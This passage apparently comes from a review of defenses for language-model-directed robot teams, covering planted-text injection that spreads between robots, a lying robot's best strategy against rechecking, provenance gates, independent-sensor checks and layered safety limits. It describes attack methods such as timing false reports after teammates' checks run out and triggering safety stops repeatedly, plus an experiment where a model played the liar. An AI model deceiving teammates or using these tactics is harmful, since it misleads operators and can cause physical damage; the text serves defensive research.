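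The limit F also becomes unreliable. The proofs for W-MSR depend on honest members following the rule whatever they receive. A robot that reads a planted instruction may stop following the rule, so a team built to withstand two compromised members could start with one and soon have five.

Designers can recover some of the older guarantees by making robots choose from a fixed list of options, such as "continue" or "turn back", and counting their votes. This gives up much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. It also doesn't stop planted text from changing how an honest robot votes.

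Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, identify a more basic gap. Filters compare members' claims only with one another, even though a robot can often check a claim by going to look.

### Checking the claim instead of the sender

#### Measuring again

In Anand and Pappas's simulation, four robots directed by language models mapped a grid of 36 squares. Each could take 14 measurements. Covering the grid took nine from each robot, which left five for checking teammates' results. If every result has at least a chance q of a second measurement, the worst error that a liar can cause for each extra alarm it risks is roughly proportional to:

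(1 − q) / q

In a test with only honest robots, the language models rechecked 72% of one robot's results, while a scripted team rechecked 35%. Raising the rate from 35% to 72% would cut the worst error per alarm from 1.86 to 0.39 in these units. The liar does the most damage with a few very large lies when the rate is below about 89%, and with many small lies that resemble measurement noise when it is higher.

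The researchers also had a language model play the liar and told it how many alarms it could set off, up to two. It told about 12 lies in each run and caused 10 to 12 extra alarms whatever the limit. A scripted liar did comparable damage with at most 1.4 extra alarms. So the model was easy to catch, but an attacker who controls a robot's software can use the script instead.

A lying robot can also wait to send false reports until its teammates have no measurements left to check them. Anand and Pappas propose setting a deadline after which robots accept no new results and saving some checks for after it, though their experiments didn't include the deadline. Reports are also harder to check outside a grid. Another robot may need many minutes to confirm that a building is empty, and by then the report may no longer be true.

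#### Keeping the source attached

Liu and colleagues propose that every piece of information carry a record of who supplied it, when, with what authority and what it may influence. The record has to stay with the information when robots repeat it. If three robots repeat one robot's claim without naming the source, a fourth robot may count three independent reports instead of one.

Huang and colleagues tested a simple defense, the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate. It compares each message with local inspections and verified plans, then labels unsupported claims before another robot or the planner uses them. With Qwen3, the average violation rate across six combinations of team structure and attacker fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. The gate only adds a warning, which the receiving model may ignore. This may be why more than a third of cases still ended in a violation. Blocking unsupported claims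 would be stricter but would also stop true reports that no other source can confirm yet.

#### Requiring independent sensors

If at most F members are compromised and F + 1 members confirm a claim from their own sensors, at least one of those members is not compromised. This check works only if the sensors can fail separately. Several cameras that capture the same misleading sign and pass it to the same model provide little more protection than one.

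*Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested cross-checking in simulation, using robots that report objects instead of sentences. The system compares what each robot reports with what others should be able to see from where they are. In a warehouse where obstacles blocked many views, 92.5% of the robots it trusted were honest, and it trusted 92.0% of the honest ones. It kept 85.0% of the real objects and lost the rest through caution. The method assumes that robots report their own positions truthfully, an assumption that spoofed satellite navigation would undermine.

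#### Limiting what a message can change

Liu and colleagues also want to limit the authority that information gains as it passes through a team. Text in a scene could help a robot describe its surroundings but never replace the operator's task. A teammate's claim could prompt a check but not change the shared map until the check succeeds. Software outside the model would enforce these limits, so they would contain many attacks even if the model can't recognise the text as malicious.

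#### Measuring spread and recovery

They call for research on an attack's infection radius and recovery time to judge whether these measures work, but define neither term. The radius could be the largest number of steps between the first compromised robot and any other robot the attack compromises. By that measure, the forwarded messages in the patrol and escort tests had a radius of at least five, since 10.3% of unsafe events were five or more steps away.

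Recovery is harder to define when language models direct the robots. When Nagaraja and colleagues used a single model call for both kitchen robots, every robot that departed from its task later returned to it. With separate calls, the targeted robot returned in four of five runs. But a robot that returns to its task may not have recovered, because false text can remain in the shared memory. In some trials of other attacks, it stayed there for up to 29 of 30 steps. A useful measure of recovery would therefore run until the team has removed the false information, not just until the robots behave normally again.

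### Fast limits below, slower checks above

A second language model can judge whether a plan makes sense, but often not quickly enough to control a moving machine. If the check takes two seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres before the answer arrives. Liu and colleagues therefore propose fast, simple checks on movement, with slower checks of the plan's meaning above them. Safety Chip, a system they review, fits between the two. It translates written safety rules into formal logic and removes from a model's plan any actions that break them.

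| Check | When it runs | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on speed, distance and area | At every control step | A collision or a flight outside the permitted area | A harmful task done at a safe speed |
| Formal rules | Before each planned action | An action that breaks a written rule | Harm that no rule covers, or a plan based on false facts |
| A second model | Occasionally, or when something looks unusual | A plan that doesn't fit the operator's task | Text that misleads both models |

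The physical limits are the most dependable of these because they don't interpret language, so no wording can make them allow a collision. They still need correct position data, and they should run in a part of the computer that the planning software can't alter. The second model is the least dependable, especially if it is the same model as the planner and reads the same text. It should use different evidence, such as the operator's original task and the robot's own sensor data, and should not receive the messages that influenced the planner.

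Slow checks are most useful for decisions that can wait. A robot can hold its position for two seconds before entering a hospital room, and a drone can wait for approval before releasing a weapon, but neither can wait that long to avoid a wall. However, if a team of robots halts whenever a message looks suspicious, an attacker can stop it by sending suspicious messages. Liu and colleagues cite *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (2026), in which attackers triggered robots' safety responses to make them stop repeatedly.
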